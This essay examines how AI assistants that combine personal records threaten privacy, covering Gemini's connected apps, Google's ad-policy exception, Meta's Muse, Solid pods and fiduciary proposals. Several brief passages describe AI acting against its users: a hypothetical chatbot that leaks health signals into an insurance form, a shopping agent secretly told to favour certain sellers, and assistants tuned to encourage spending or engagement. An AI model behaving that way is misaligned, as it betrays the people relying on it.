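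The general duty to preserve new logs ended, but OpenAI still had to hand over the 20 million logs. The users had no part in the dispute. They had some protection because OpenAI had to anonymise the logs and a protective order restricted their use, although removing names does not always prevent identification. A lifelog would reveal more than chat logs, and anonymity could not protect a person whose records were requested by name. Police who want someone's payments, movements and messages would normally have to approach several companies, but a combined record gives them one place to ask. Solove's *The AI Threat to Privacy* argues that traditional privacy law developed to deal with individual intrusions, while government agencies now obtain company data by purchase, subpoena or partnership.

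### Prices and persuasion

A seller can benefit from the record without seeing it. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical cancer survivor who has a legal right not to tell insurers about the illness. The survivor tells a chatbot with memory switched on that they fear the cancer will return. Later the chatbot helps with an insurance form. Its draft doesn't mention cancer but does mention regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. The insurer's software, which has no access to the chats, rates the applicant as a higher risk.

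In their account, each step is lawful, and the harm requires all of them. Someone who checked only the chatbot or only the insurer would find nothing to correct. They base the argument on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. The survivor shared the fear to get support, but it affected an insurance decision. The example illustrates how a profile could influence a price, but it is not evidence of how often this happens.

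Some evidence on persuasion comes from Chen and colleagues, who found that Facebook showed gambling ads more often to socially and economically vulnerable people. This could happen without any advertiser asking for it, because Facebook's delivery system adjusts ads to the responses it predicts. The study measured who saw the ads, not whether they gambled more. An assistant with a lifelog could presumably go further than an ad system, since the lifelog would show when its user was short of money or sleeping badly, and people already ask assistants what to do.

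People seem to care who uses such inferences. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences drawn from their own chats. Participants were more curious than distressed, though most found at least one inference uncomfortable. They were generally comfortable with the assistant's maker using the inferences, but much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps doing so. The study is small, but it suggests that people don't experience every inference as a harm. The participants' discomfort with advertisers is relevant because OpenAI has already introduced ads based on the context of conversations.

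### What if the data already exists?

A defender of lifelogs can correctly reply that all this information exists anyway. The bank will have a record of Ines's pharmacy payment whether or not she uses an assistant. The reply is strongest for a company like Google, which may already hold her email, photos and map history.

The US Supreme Court considered a similar argument in the 1989 Reporters Committee case, which Open Rights Group mentions in its account of aggregation. Journalists wanted the FBI's compiled criminal record of a man and argued that the events in it were already public. The court held that a single summary affected the man's privacy in a way that papers scattered across courthouses and police stations did not, since few people would do the work of finding them all.

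AI has made that work much cheaper. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) describes how AI agents can match fragments from different platforms to one person at low cost and draw conclusions that no single source supports. Having old posts and staff pages scattered across different sites may therefore offer a person little protection. But an outsider's agent can't search Ines's bank account, mailbox or sleep data, which are behind separate logins. It also has to guess whether two accounts belong to the same Ines. Anyone who gets into a lifelog avoids both obstacles, because its records are already together and known to belong to one person.

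Joining the records can also create new data. If the software saves "probably has depression" as a fact about Ines, it adds a statement that none of the original services held. Even if the statement is wrong and she only had a bad knee, a thief could steal it or a court could demand it like any other entry.

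## What do current assistants hold, and what do their settings control?

Gemini stores conclusions about its users too. In *About personalization with Connected Apps*, a help page for people who link their accounts to the assistant, Google calls these conclusions "personal insights" about users, their relationships and the people in their lives. It warns that the data may concern health, race or religion. What then happens to an insight depends on several separate settings and on which Google service the person was using.

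### What Gemini reads

When Woodward announced these connections in January 2026 as Personal Intelligence, they covered Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. Google has since added Contacts and Google Wallet, and it now bundles Gmail with Calendar, Drive, Chat and its other office apps. Wallet contains payment methods and, for people who have linked a bank through a service such as Plaid, details of their financial accounts. Gemini can also access anything that arrives in a connected app later.

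Depending on the user's settings, Gemini uses their photo library to infer their interests, their relationships to the people pictured, and where they have been. It does this partly by matching the user's face with the place and time saved with each photo. Google excludes Timeline, its map of where a person's phone has been, from Gemini's connection to Maps, but a few hundred dated photos with coordinates could reveal much of the same history.

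An assistant that read Ines's accounts this way would also have Marta's face from the photos and her address and birthday from Ines's contacts, although Marta never connected anything to it.

### One email and six settings

A choice about connecting, remembering, training, advertising, human review or deletion often leaves the others unchanged, which makes them easy to confuse. Suppose that Nora, who lives in Chicago, connected Gmail to Gemini in June 2026. On 2 November, she gets a two-line email confirming two nights at a hotel in Rochester, Minnesota, across the road from the Mayo Clinic, where she has an appointment. She then asks Gemini where she can eat near her hotel.

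Gemini can search only the accounts a user connects. Nora's choice in June covers the November email, so Gemini finds the booking and suggests some restaurants in Rochester. Google Search connects to Gmail separately, and she controls that connection from a different menu. Shah (2026), in *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?*, notes that people who disconnect Gmail from Search can still use Gmail in the Gemini app.

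Gemini then saves the chat in a log called Gemini Apps activity, which by default deletes entries after 18 months, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Nora can change the period to 3 or 36 months, or turn off automatic deletion. Google stores only a rough location with each chat, an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users, but this does little to protect Nora's privacy because the chat itself mentions Rochester. If the separate Memory setting is on, Gemini can also use this chat to personalise later ones. Nora can ask "What do you know about me?" and correct the summary. Even if she disconnects Gmail, Memory can still draw on chats in which Gemini used her email.

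Google trains on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini takes from the inbox, but not on the inbox itself. Google says that if an email is brief or particularly relevant, the summary "may just be the email". Nora's email is both, so its summary may be the full text. Google's filtering may remove her name before training, but the hotel and dates might remain.

Nora can keep future Gemini chats out of training by turning off the Keep activity setting. But Gemini can't use Gmail while that setting is off, so in ordinary chats she can't have it read her email and also opt out of training. Google doesn't train on temporary chats, which it keeps for 72 hours. Google also turns chats into anonymised data to improve its services, and no Gemini setting controls that.

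Google does not use Gemini chats to show ads and promises to tell users clearly if this changes. This rule does not cover everything Nora does in Gemini. If she adds a suitcase to her Google shopping basket there, Google saves the order in Wallet and may use it for ads, depending on her settings.

Human reviewers, some of whom work for outside companies, read a subset of Gemini chats. They judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to an outside company. When Keep activity is off, reviewers don't read new chats to improve the service, but they may still read them for safety. Feedback is another exception. If someone with the setting off complains to Google about an answer, Google also collects their last 24 hours of chats, including uploads and data from connected apps, and may keep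 them for up to three years.

Finally, suppose Nora comes home and deletes the hotel email. The chat about Rochester stays in her Gemini activity, and Gemini may take days to stop using the deleted email. Disconnecting Gmail doesn't delete the chat either, so she has to delete it separately. If a reviewer has already seen the chat, Google may keep that copy for up to three years, possibly until late 2029. If she had asked Gemini to book a table, it might also have saved website logins and files on a remote browser and computer, which she would have to clear in another menu. None of these deletions would change a model already trained on the text.

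### The October exception for ads

If Nora asks the same question in Google Search, with Gmail connected there, the rule on ads is different. In July 2026, Google's privacy policy still ruled out personalised ads based on content from Drive, Gmail or Photos, without exceptions. *Blink and you missed it* (Ghedin, 2026) compares that sentence with the version of 16 October, which makes an exception for people who choose to share this data with another Google service that can show personalised ads.

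The policy's general sentence on ads also changed, according to a comparison of the two versions in *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (anoni.net community, 2026). The sentence used to list a user's "interests and activity" as the basis for personalised ads, and now lists "interests, activity, or personalized content from Google services".

For now the exception applies to Search, but Google defines Search broadly. Connecting Gmail and Photos once shares their data with ordinary search, Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels, Translate, News, the Discover feed of recommended articles, and AI Mode, which answers questions in conversation. In Google's example, someone asks about a recent hotel booking, and Search uses details from the booking email to suggest things to do nearby. For Nora, this could lead to an ad for a restaurant in Rochester.

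Ghedin writes that sharing content with Gemini also makes it available for ads. Google's notice contradicts this for chats in the Gemini app, and Shah also reports that Google doesn't use data from the app for ads. But the new exception covers any Google service that supports personalised ads, so if Google brought such ads to Gemini, the exception could cover them without a further change to its wording. Google would still have to tell Gemini users, as it has promised.

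### Google's reply

According to the anoni.net community, Google told Ars Technica that connecting apps is entirely opt-in. Google also said that ads would continue to reflect things like the question, the context of the answer and the user's interests, but that it would not base them directly on the Gmail inbox or Photos library. In its help pages, Google says that advertisers get no access to either, and that it doesn't show personalised ads based on sensitive categories such as health or religion.

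The word "directly" matters because Google can keep its word about the inbox and still use an excerpt from it. Google's help page for Search says that Search may use summaries, excerpts and inferences from email and photos to personalise results, and that "That same info may be used to show you ads." An excerpt from a long email might leave out most of the private content, but Nora's email is only two lines, so there may be little difference between it and an excerpt.

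The protections still have some value. A restaurant that buys an ad cannot read Nora's booking, and the ban on health-based ads should prevent ads for cancer treatment. It is less clear whether the ban covers ads based on a hotel booking, which Google might treat as travel data even when the hotel is opposite a hospital. An ad for cheap long stays near the Mayo Clinic would not need to mention health.

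Users choose to connect their apps, as Google says, but some, such as those who connected Gmail to Search in the spring, did so when the privacy policy ruled out these ads. The Verge reported that people who had already connected their apps might now see the ads. In the July policy, Google also promised to ask for consent before using information for a purpose the policy did not cover. That promise no longer applies to these ads because the policy now covers them.

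Shah believes most people would have refused if Google had asked them. That is a guess, but Google could have tested it by asking users separately about ads. Users can limit personalised ads in My Ad Centre, Google's page of ad settings, which should also help limit ads based on email. But the only way Shah describes to stop Search from using new Gmail and Photos data for ads is to cut off its access, which also ends the personalised answers.

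When users disconnect the apps, Google warns them that it can still use data it has already collected, including for ads. To prevent this, they have to delete their Search services history on another page. That history may remain even if they delete the original email or photo (Sood, 2026, *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos*).

Before the change, the journalist Jared Newman wrote that Google was not using a new AI feature to draw on email for ads, but would not guarantee that this would last. Lena Cohen, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told him it was "unacceptable" that the answer was so unclear to ordinary users and that it took a journalist to get one.

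### One photo under three sets of rules

Google Photos has its own Gemini features, such as Ask Photos, which answers questions about a user's library. Their terms are stricter than the Gemini app's, as Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* explains. Google does not use this data to train generative models outside Photos. Reviewers don't read Ask Photos answers unless the user sends feedback or Google is dealing with abuse. They may read questions that Google has disconnected from the user's account, but users can turn this off.

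Suppose Nora has a photo of herself outside the hotel in Rochester. If she finds it with Ask Photos, those terms apply. If she connects Photos to the Gemini app and asks about her trip, Google may train its general models on a summary of the photo or an inference from it, such as "visited Rochester in November". If she connects Photos to Search, the photo may also influence her ads.

The privacy hub has a section headed "Never used for Ads", but its first sentence now contains the same kind of exception as the privacy policy, for people who make Photos data available to services that support ads. Someone who read only the heading would wrongly think it applied without exception to a connected library.

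Google's terms thus depend on which service reads the photo, which makes it hard to say what has happened to any particular one. Nora would need to know every service that had used it and what her settings were each time, and she could lose track by asking the same question in a different app.

### Muse

Meta launched Muse, an agent that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, in early September 2026. Meta suggests using it for tasks such as filling out forms, negotiating for the user and replying to emails, according to *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, an analysis by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group. Each user gets a virtual machine, a separate computer simulated in software, which holds both the agent and the user's data, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy*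 (2026).

By default, Meta can train its models on what people do with Muse, but users can turn this off. Fried (2026), in *Meta needs you to believe it cares about privacy*, doesn't mention any loss of features for those who do. Google's approach is almost the reverse. It leaves Gmail disconnected from Gemini until the user opts in, but anyone who connects it has to allow training on ordinary chats.

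Fried also reports that Muse will not supply the kind of data used for the targeted advertising that pays for most of Meta's services. This is a big change for Meta, whose privacy policy once let it use almost everything people did with its assistant.

Meta has other ways to make money from Muse. Heavy users can pay $20 or $100 a month, but Meta expects most use to be free. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, says the company will eventually profit by "taking a small fee from transactions".

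Such a fee gives Meta less reason to build advertising profiles, but it also gives Meta a reason to encourage spending. If the fee were 1%, for example, Meta would earn $4 when Muse booked a $400 flight, more when it booked a more expensive one, and nothing when it advised the user to stay at home. There is no evidence here that Muse pushes people to spend, and an agent that did so openly might lose their trust. But the incentive is a good reason to take seriously EPIC's warning that the word "agent" can suggest a duty to act in the user's best interest, which today's systems don't have.

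Some of Muse's privacy improvements do not apply to people who use Meta AI, the company's older assistant, through Facebook, Instagram or its own app. As with Google Photos, the same question can therefore come under different terms in different apps.

Muse's terms compare with Google's as follows:

| Service | Personal data it can use | Training | Ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Gmail and other office apps, Photos, Contacts, Wallet, Search, YouTube | Uses chats, summaries, excerpts and inferences while Keep activity is on | Does not use chats |
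| Google Search | Gmail and Photos, if connected | Uses summaries, excerpts and inferences | May use summaries, excerpts and inferences |
| Gemini features in Photos | Photo library, face names and Google account information | Does not train generative models outside Photos | Does not use Photos data unless the user connects it to a service with ads |
| Muse | Emails and other data for the user's tasks | On by default, but users can turn it off | Does not supply the data behind Meta's usual targeted ads |

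Meta could also change these terms. Shah calls the old rule on Gmail and Photos one of Google's longest-standing privacy promises, and Google still added an exception. Muse's promise was only a few months old at the end of 2026. Fried argues that Meta will need a new track record to overcome the distrust its past use of data created.

### Defaults and the people who change them

Defaults matter most when few people change them, but neither Google's notice for Gemini nor Fried's account of Muse includes figures on how many do. The most useful figures would be the share of Muse users who have turned off training, and the share of people with connected apps who disconnected them from Search after 16 October.

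In March 2026, Google showed eligible Gemini users a card inviting them to connect their apps, with the options "Connect all", "Choose apps" and "Don't connect". The choice was clear, and refusing took no more effort than accepting. But "Connect all" was the quickest way to get the feature, and someone who wanted to leave out their photos had to go through a list.

Disconnecting Gmail and Photos from Search takes more work. Shah's instructions have six steps and go through "Data & privacy", "Personalization settings" and "Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services" before reaching the connected apps. Ghedin, who writes a technology blog, looked for the screen and couldn't find it, perhaps because everything was already off in an old account. One blogger's experience doesn't show how most people manage, but someone who hadn't heard of the October change would have had little reason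 to look for the screen.

Some defaults protect people who never open the menus. Google leaves Gmail disconnected by default, and it does not use audio or video from spoken Gemini conversations to improve its services unless the user allows it. But Google may train on the written transcripts while Keep activity is on, so someone who refused to share recordings could still be sharing what they said.

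Google also leaves much of the judgement about connected apps to users. In the April 2026 version of its Search help page, Google asked people not to connect apps containing personal or confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see or Google to use for training. The warning is fair but hard to follow, because almost any inbox contains such information. Search connected to Gmail as a whole, so Nora could not have shared her restaurant reservations and left out the letters from the Mayo Clinic.

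## Who should hold and control the record?

Nora has to work with Google's settings because Google holds her record. She could instead keep it on her own hardware, leave it with a custodian such as a bank, telecom company or government, or join a trust or cooperative that manages data for many people. The ratings below are rough judgements, and a particular bank or home computer could do much better or worse.

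| Holder | Security skill | Incentives | Ease of leaving | Exposure to the state | Work for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's maker | High | May profit from ads, training or fees | Low, since a rival has to learn about the user afresh | Police and courts can go to one company | Little |
| User's own hardware | Varies widely | The user's own | Nobody to leave | Police usually have to search a home or device | A lot |
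| Bank, telecom company or government | Usually high | May want the data for its own decisions | Good if hosts share a standard | Highest with a government host | Little |
| Trust or cooperative | Has to hire experts | Duty to its members | Depends on its rules | Similar to a company | Little after joining |

### Leaving it with the assistant's maker

Google has skilled security staff, already stores Nora's email and runs the assistant that reads it. She has nothing to install, and if she loses her phone, her record survives. Most people will probably find this arrangement good enough.

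Halevy thought that no single company was trusted enough to store everything. In an August 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg wrote that personal agents should have a fully private mode in which even Meta "cannot see or grant access to your information". In late September, Fried reported that Meta would soon offer such an option in Muse.

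If the mode works, it would also limit what the state can get, because Meta could not hand over data it could not read. American law already gives some protection. After a credit union robbery in Virginia in 2019, police used a warrant to make Google turn over location records for phones in the area. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Chatrie v. United States* that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026). The court had ruled in 2018 that police conduct a search when they get days or months of location data from a phone company. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the new case concerned only a few hours of data, from an app maker.

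The justices left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*, 2026). Police with a valid warrant can still get Nora's movements from one company without entering her home. The ruling also concerns police searches, so it would not have helped the ChatGPT users whose logs went to newspaper publishers in a civil case.

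A private mode does less to address Meta's incentives. An agent can steer its user even if nobody at Meta sees the data, because the software still reads it. Meta could also earn its planned transaction fees in private mode. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* found that the essay doesn't use the words "subscription" or "profit" either.

### Stores under the user's control

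Berners-Lee wants people to keep their data in their own stores and decide which companies may use it. Inrupt's *The Web's Inventor on Building AI That Benefits Everyone* (2025) summarises a newspaper article in which he gave two reasons. People who have all their data in one place can find connections in it, and agents that use such a store can "really work for you". Keeping everything in one place is also the main danger, since a thief could find the same connections. Berners-Lee also has a commercial interest, because he co-founded Inrupt, which sells software for pods.

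The security expert Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer put more weight on accuracy. Their July 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, *How the Solid Protocol Restores Digital Agency*, first published on Inrupt's blog, cites a 2019 audit in which at least 40% of the personal details from data brokers were "not at all" accurate. The journalist Julia Angwin sent corrections to the main brokers, but many of the errors returned within six months. If companies read a person's details from one store, that person could correct each mistake just once. But a broker that makes money from its own copy has little reason to switch to a shared one.

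Users could also lie about themselves. One reader of the essay asked whether he could now call himself an admiral with a law degree. Schneier and Ottenheimer's design would address this by having a hospital or university digitally sign each record it issues, and anyone could check the signature. A signature proves who issued a record and that nobody has changed it since, but the issuer could still have got the facts wrong.

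They say users could host these stores anywhere. Ines could run hers on a computer at home, where no company would profit from it and police would normally have to come to her door for it. Her laptop could run simple question-answering software, as the students' laptops did in the ReQAP test. But she would have to install updates, make backups and notice break-ins herself, and even Gordon Bell's team lost data to a failed drive.

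Many people could not manage this. Another reader, who signs as Robin, helps three people who have used email and online shopping for years but cannot follow newer steps such as a second login check. Robin often has to log in as them to fix their problems, and points out that a scoundrel would do the same with a different intent. A third reader predicted that if a law required everyone to have a personal store, most people would hand the job to another company.

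### Pod hosts, banks and governments

Solid's supporters also expect most people to use a cloud host they trust, as Berners-Lee and other panelists wrote in their replies to questions from a July 2026 webinar (EDM Association, *One copy of the truth*, 2026). One questioner had signed up for a community pod in 2018 and lost access in 2020, when the service suddenly shut down. The panel replied that all free pod services in 2018 were experiments for developers, and that most hosted services still are. Another questioner asked how anyone could trust a host, and the panel replied that trust would have to come from experience, or from banks and governments that people already trust.

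For now, that is a good reason not to put the only copy of a lifelog in a free pod. The Open Data Institute, the British non-profit that looks after the Solid standard, wants to build a market of hosts that guarantee to keep customers' data safe and let them move it elsewhere. The EDM Association, a trade group for data managers, plans to certify hosts. Certification would help with poor security and sudden closures, but it can't remove a host's interest in the data.

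A bank, for example, already checks identities, protects valuable records and answers to regulators. Ines's bank also knows about her €14 payment to the pharmacy. If it hosted her map history and sleep data as well, it would hold most of the signals that pointed to depression, and it might want to use them when deciding whether to give her a mortgage. A telecom company has similar strengths and already knows roughly where her phone is. A government can serve people who can't pay and is unlikely to go out of business, but if its police wanted the data, they would be asking another part of the same state for it.

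The Solid panel suggested splitting the storage. Ines would see one store, but her financial data would stay at her bank and her medical data with her doctor. This may be the best way to use custodians, because each would mostly hold data it already has and a single break-in would expose less. Her assistant would still combine the data whenever it answered a question.

### Do pods put people in control?

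In *Data Portability Revisited*, Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues (2025) argue that pods from companies and governments leave those organisations in charge. They start with the legal right to data portability, which they think mainly serves companies. A user can ask for a copy of their data or have one company send it to another. The copy usually comes as a JSON file, which programmers can use but most people can't, and the law gives the user nowhere to put it. In a transfer, both companies keep processing the data and get most of the value.

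They also think that sending data between companies gets riskier as the number of companies grows. If every service exchanges data with every other, three services need three connections and seven need 21. By the same formula, a person with 80 apps would need 3,160. The real number would be far lower, because few people would want to connect apps as unrelated as a torch and a bank.

Fenwick and colleagues accept that pods improve these exchanges by putting the user at the centre. But they expect many organisations to issue pods, each with another copy of the user's details. Ines might have one from the Flemish government, which planned to give every citizen a pod from birth, and others from a broadcaster and a shop, leaving her with more copies to protect than before. Fenwick and colleagues also object that data in a pod is "accessible by default", because the system's main purpose is to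 help companies use their customers' data.

One proposal is for people to keep their data in a personal space that only they can open. Software in that space would collect their records from services such as Google Maps and Amazon. Apps would run inside the space instead of taking the data out. For example, an app could compare a user's heart rate with the films they watched on Netflix and show the result only to them. An outside app that needed some of the data would have to explain why and get the user's permission.

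One of the four, Paulius Jurcys, co-founded Prifina, which builds stores of this kind and which the article cites as an example of its preferred model. The article states his role there. His interest does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at what he and his colleagues say about a rival design.

Fenwick and colleagues give weak evidence for their claim that apps can read a Solid pod by default. They cite a passage saying that people can revoke access to most kinds of data, with exceptions where compliance rules require it. These exceptions limit the user's control, but they don't mean that any app can read a pod until its owner objects. Schneier and Ottenheimer describe explicit permissions, such as "Alice can read this document". Fenwick and colleagues' own model also lets outside apps in by permission, so the two designs are more alike than they suggest.

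Solid developers had defended keeping copies of the same data two years earlier. In *Re: Detailed response to Ruben's blog* (2023), a W3C mailing-list exchange, Angelo Veltens calls copies a feature because each document can have its own permissions and deserve a different amount of trust. His example is a birth date that appears in an official certificate, an address book and a list of birthdays. Henry Story calls copies a necessity. According to Solid Project's *Get involved*, people may use one pod or several.

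This is a good defence of copies that Ines makes on purpose. It doesn't help much if five organisations each give her a pod she didn't ask for. But the user-held space adds a copy too, because Google and Amazon would keep their own records after Ines collected copies.

Fenwick and colleagues make a stronger case about whom pods are for. Someone at the July webinar asked why companies would give up control of valuable data. The Solid panel answered that they wouldn't have to, and listed "a better 360-degree view of customers" among the benefits. A company could offer pods for that reason and still give its customers more control than they have now. Ines would need to know who chose the pod's settings, who pays for it and whether she could move it to another host.

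### Trusts and cooperatives

A data trust would do the work that Ines has no time for. In an ordinary trust, trustees manage money or property for other people and have a legal duty to act in their interest. The trustees of a data trust would manage data, or the right to grant access to it, under the same duty. In a data cooperative, the members would own the organisation and vote on its rules or elect the people who run it.

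The main advantage of a trust is bargaining power. If Nora refuses to let Google train on summaries of her email, she loses a useful feature and Google hardly notices. If a trust with a million members refused, Google might offer better terms. The trustees could also hire lawyers and security experts that no single member could afford.

Members of a data trust will disagree about who should see their records. One may want to give health records to cancer researchers while another wants nobody to see them, so the trust would have to let each member choose or make some accept the majority's choice. It would also need money, and if it earned fees by sharing data, it would have a reason to share more. The trust could manage only the permissions and leave the records where they are, to avoid creating a single store of a million lifelogs for thieves to attack.

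### A duty of loyalty

In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, Balkin (2014), a law professor at Yale, proposes that technology companies owe their users a duty of loyalty similar to the one trustees owe their members. The proposal builds on the law of fiduciaries, people who are legally required to act in someone else's interest. Doctors, lawyers and accountants learn sensitive things about their clients and may not use that information against them. Online companies do too, but they mostly owe users only what their contracts promise, and they can usually change the contracts. Balkin would give them a duty not to use the data against their users, whatever the contract said. A court could then have asked whether Google's October exception for ads was loyal to users, as well as whether Google had announced it properly.

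Under Balkin's proposal, a company's duties would depend on the service and on how much people rely on it, so Facebook would not have all the duties of a children's doctor. barnoldlaw's *Fiduciaries* (2020) reprints the abstract of a later article in which Balkin names three duties: confidentiality, care and loyalty. These should "run with the data", so that a company could share a record only with others who were under the same duties. The government would also need a warrant to get data from an information fiduciary. By 2020 the idea had support in both main American parties, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2020).

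The best-known critics are Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, and the Columbia law professor David Pozen. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) warn that the idea could make people complacent about the power of large platforms. In *Symposium*, a shorter summary, they point out that Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users. A doctor needs to know a patient's symptoms, but Facebook could connect friends without tracking them across the web. More than two-thirds of users didn't know that the company classified their interests, so they could hardly have agreed to it. Solove replied on TeachPrivacy that Khan and Pozen took the idea "far too literally", because in his version, at least, it was a source of concepts for privacy law rather than a direct application of fiduciary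 law.

Some of these objections are weaker for assistants than for social networks. Gemini does need Nora's hotel booking to find a restaurant nearby, and it gives her individual advice. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) argues that systems that present themselves as advisers should have an adviser's duties. Under those duties, if Nora asked about small-business loans, an assistant whose maker took money from payday lenders would have to disclose that. Erickson notes that conversational AI has no such duty today.

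Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, places the fiduciary duty on the company that controls the assistant's behaviour and memory. The duty begins when the company's design presents the assistant as acting for the user and invites the user to rely on it. In Lange's view, a general assistant that someone has used for months and trusted with personal details already qualifies. The company could break the duty without causing harm, for example by tuning the assistant to keep people talking. Lange leaves aside models that people run on their own computers, where it is less clear who would owe the duty.

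The conflict of interest remains. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a shopping agent with secret instructions to favour certain sellers even when others are cheaper. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) counts the use of confidential data for marketing or training new models as a failure to act in a user's interest. Companies obey plenty of laws that cost their shareholders money, so a duty to users is possible in principle. Enforcing it would be harder, because the shopper sees only the recommendation and not the cheaper offer.

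Much therefore depends on how strict the duty is. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) says lawmakers must decide this separately from whether to have a duty at all. A strict duty might ban an ad based on Nora's hotel booking, while a lenient one might allow it if Google disclosed the practice, which would change little. Khan and Pozen say that Balkin has ruled out ending advertising based on users' behaviour, and they don't see how users could come first while such advertising continues.

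The two sides are closer on market power. Balkin agrees that a duty of loyalty can't replace competition law, and would also require companies to make their services work with rival apps that accept the same duties. Nora could then leave a disloyal assistant, which may protect her better than a lawsuit she would have to pay for.

### Whose record is it?

Supporters of personal stores often say that people should own their data. Fenwick and colleagues want people to have "dominion" over it, and call it both a unique economic asset and an inseparable part of who someone is. These descriptions support different rules, since people can sell an asset but most would not want anyone to buy a part of who they are. Data also differs from most property because a buyer can get a perfect copy while the seller keeps the original. Ines might also hold a driving licence in her own pod but be unable to change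 the birth date on it.

The bigger problem is that much of a lifelog concerns other people. The photo from the dinner shows Marta, and messages involve at least two people. If a genetic test showed that Ines had inherited a harmful gene variant from one of their parents, Marta would have about a 50% chance of carrying it too. Full ownership would let Ines give that result to an assistant or sell it to a research company without asking Marta, who might not want to know the result.

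A veto over everything that mentions her would give Marta too much control. She could delete the dinner from Ines's memory aid, and an abusive partner could use the same power to remove evidence. It would be more sensible to set different rules for different uses. Ines could keep the photo and search it for herself, but need Marta's agreement before an assistant sent it to another company or drew conclusions about Marta's health. This follows contextual integrity, because Marta let Ines take the photo as her sister, not for an insurer. These rules would also create many permission requests, which people might start approving without reading.

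Personal stores could reduce the problem for some kinds of data. Marta could keep her address in her own pod and let Ines's address book read it. She could then correct it once if she moved, and withdraw access if they fell out. That wouldn't work for a photo of both of them or a conversation between them, because neither has an obvious claim to be the only source. People like those Robin helps need another kind of shared control, which lets a helper fix a login without being able to read medical letters.

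Proposals about companies' duties differ in how much they protect people like Marta. Balkin's later article extends the duties to anyone whose data a company collects, so Google would owe Marta loyalty too. Lange deals only with the relationship between a company and each user, and leaves conflicts between users for later work. A private mode wouldn't fully protect people like Marta either. Alan Butler, the director of EPIC, told Fried that confidential processing does not solve the problem of devices recording people who are just going about their day. If Ines wore Meta's camera glasses to dinner, the mode might keep the recording from Meta, but Ines would still have it and Marta might never know about it.

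## How does a Solid pod store data and grant access to it?

Most online services store people's data, log them in and supply the application. Google does all three when Nora asks Gemini about her trip. Solid allows a different party to do each job. If Ines kept her record in a pod, she could rent storage from one company, log in through another and use apps from several more. The apps would all work on the same stored copy of her data.

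For this to work, every pod has to accept the same commands. When Berners-Lee asked the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, to review Solid's architecture, he wrote that with a universal interface "you don’t have to change the store when you make a new app". Today, someone who switches to a new restaurant app usually starts with an empty history. If the old app had kept its data in Ines's pod, she could let the new one read the same file.

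### Files, folders and web addresses

A pod is a web server with rules about who may use each file. The Solid Community Group's *Solid Protocol*, the project's main specification, builds on HTTP, the system of requests and answers that browsers use to fetch web pages. Every item in a pod is a "resource" with its own web address. An app sends a GET request to read it, a PUT, POST or PATCH request to write to it, and a DELETE request to remove it. Folders, known in Solid as containers, have addresses that end in a slash. Part of Ines's pod might look like this:

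```
/dining/2025/visits.ttl
/dining/2026/visits.ttl
/health/food-diary.ttl
/health/sleep-2025.ttl
```

A pod can hold ordinary files such as photos and PDFs. Solid also supports linked data, which breaks information into short statements with a subject, a property and a value. One of Ines's restaurant visits might look like this:

```
<#visit-31>
    a schema:EatAction ;
    schema:location <#baan-thai> ;
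    schema:startTime "2025-05-16T19:30:00+02:00" .
```

These three statements record that visit 31 was a meal, that it took place at Baan Thai and that it began at 19:30 on 16 May 2025. The prefix `schema` refers to a public vocabulary that defines terms such as `startTime`. An app that supports the vocabulary can use the file even if its developers don't know about the app that wrote it. If every app used its own field names, each would need a translation for every other app's data.

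Solid doesn't require developers to use the same vocabulary, so one app might record a dinner as a meal and another as a calendar event. Developers whose apps share data in a pod still have to agree on what the data means. Berners-Lee described agreements between apps, on contacts and chat for example, as a separate question for the future. The Solid Community Group's *Solid Application Interoperability* is a separate draft on how apps can share data in pods.

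### Identity and login

A WebID is a web address that stands for a person, an organisation or a piece of software. Ines's might be `ines.example/profile#me`. The page at that address is her profile, which lists the login services she trusts to confirm her identity. This list helps prevent impersonation. Anyone can set up a login service and have it sign a statement that they are Ines, but a pod that receives the statement checks her profile and rejects it because the service isn't listed there.

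If the address belongs to the company that hosts her pod, Ines could lose that address when she leaves. She would then lose any access to other people's pods that they had granted to it, so she would be safer with her own domain name.

Solid's login system, Solid-OIDC, extends OpenID Connect, which is behind many of the buttons that let people log in to one website with an account from another. *Solid-OIDC Primer* (Morgan, Coburn and Bosquet, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who wants to use an app called Decent Photos to see an album in her friend Bob's pod. The app sends Alice to her own login service, so it never sees her password. The service checks that a public document about the app lists the address to which Alice will return, so another site can't pose as Decent Photos and collect the result of the login. The service then issues a signed token that identifies Alice and is tied to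 a secret key held by the app. The app uses the key to sign a new proof for every request, so a thief who copied only the token could not use it.

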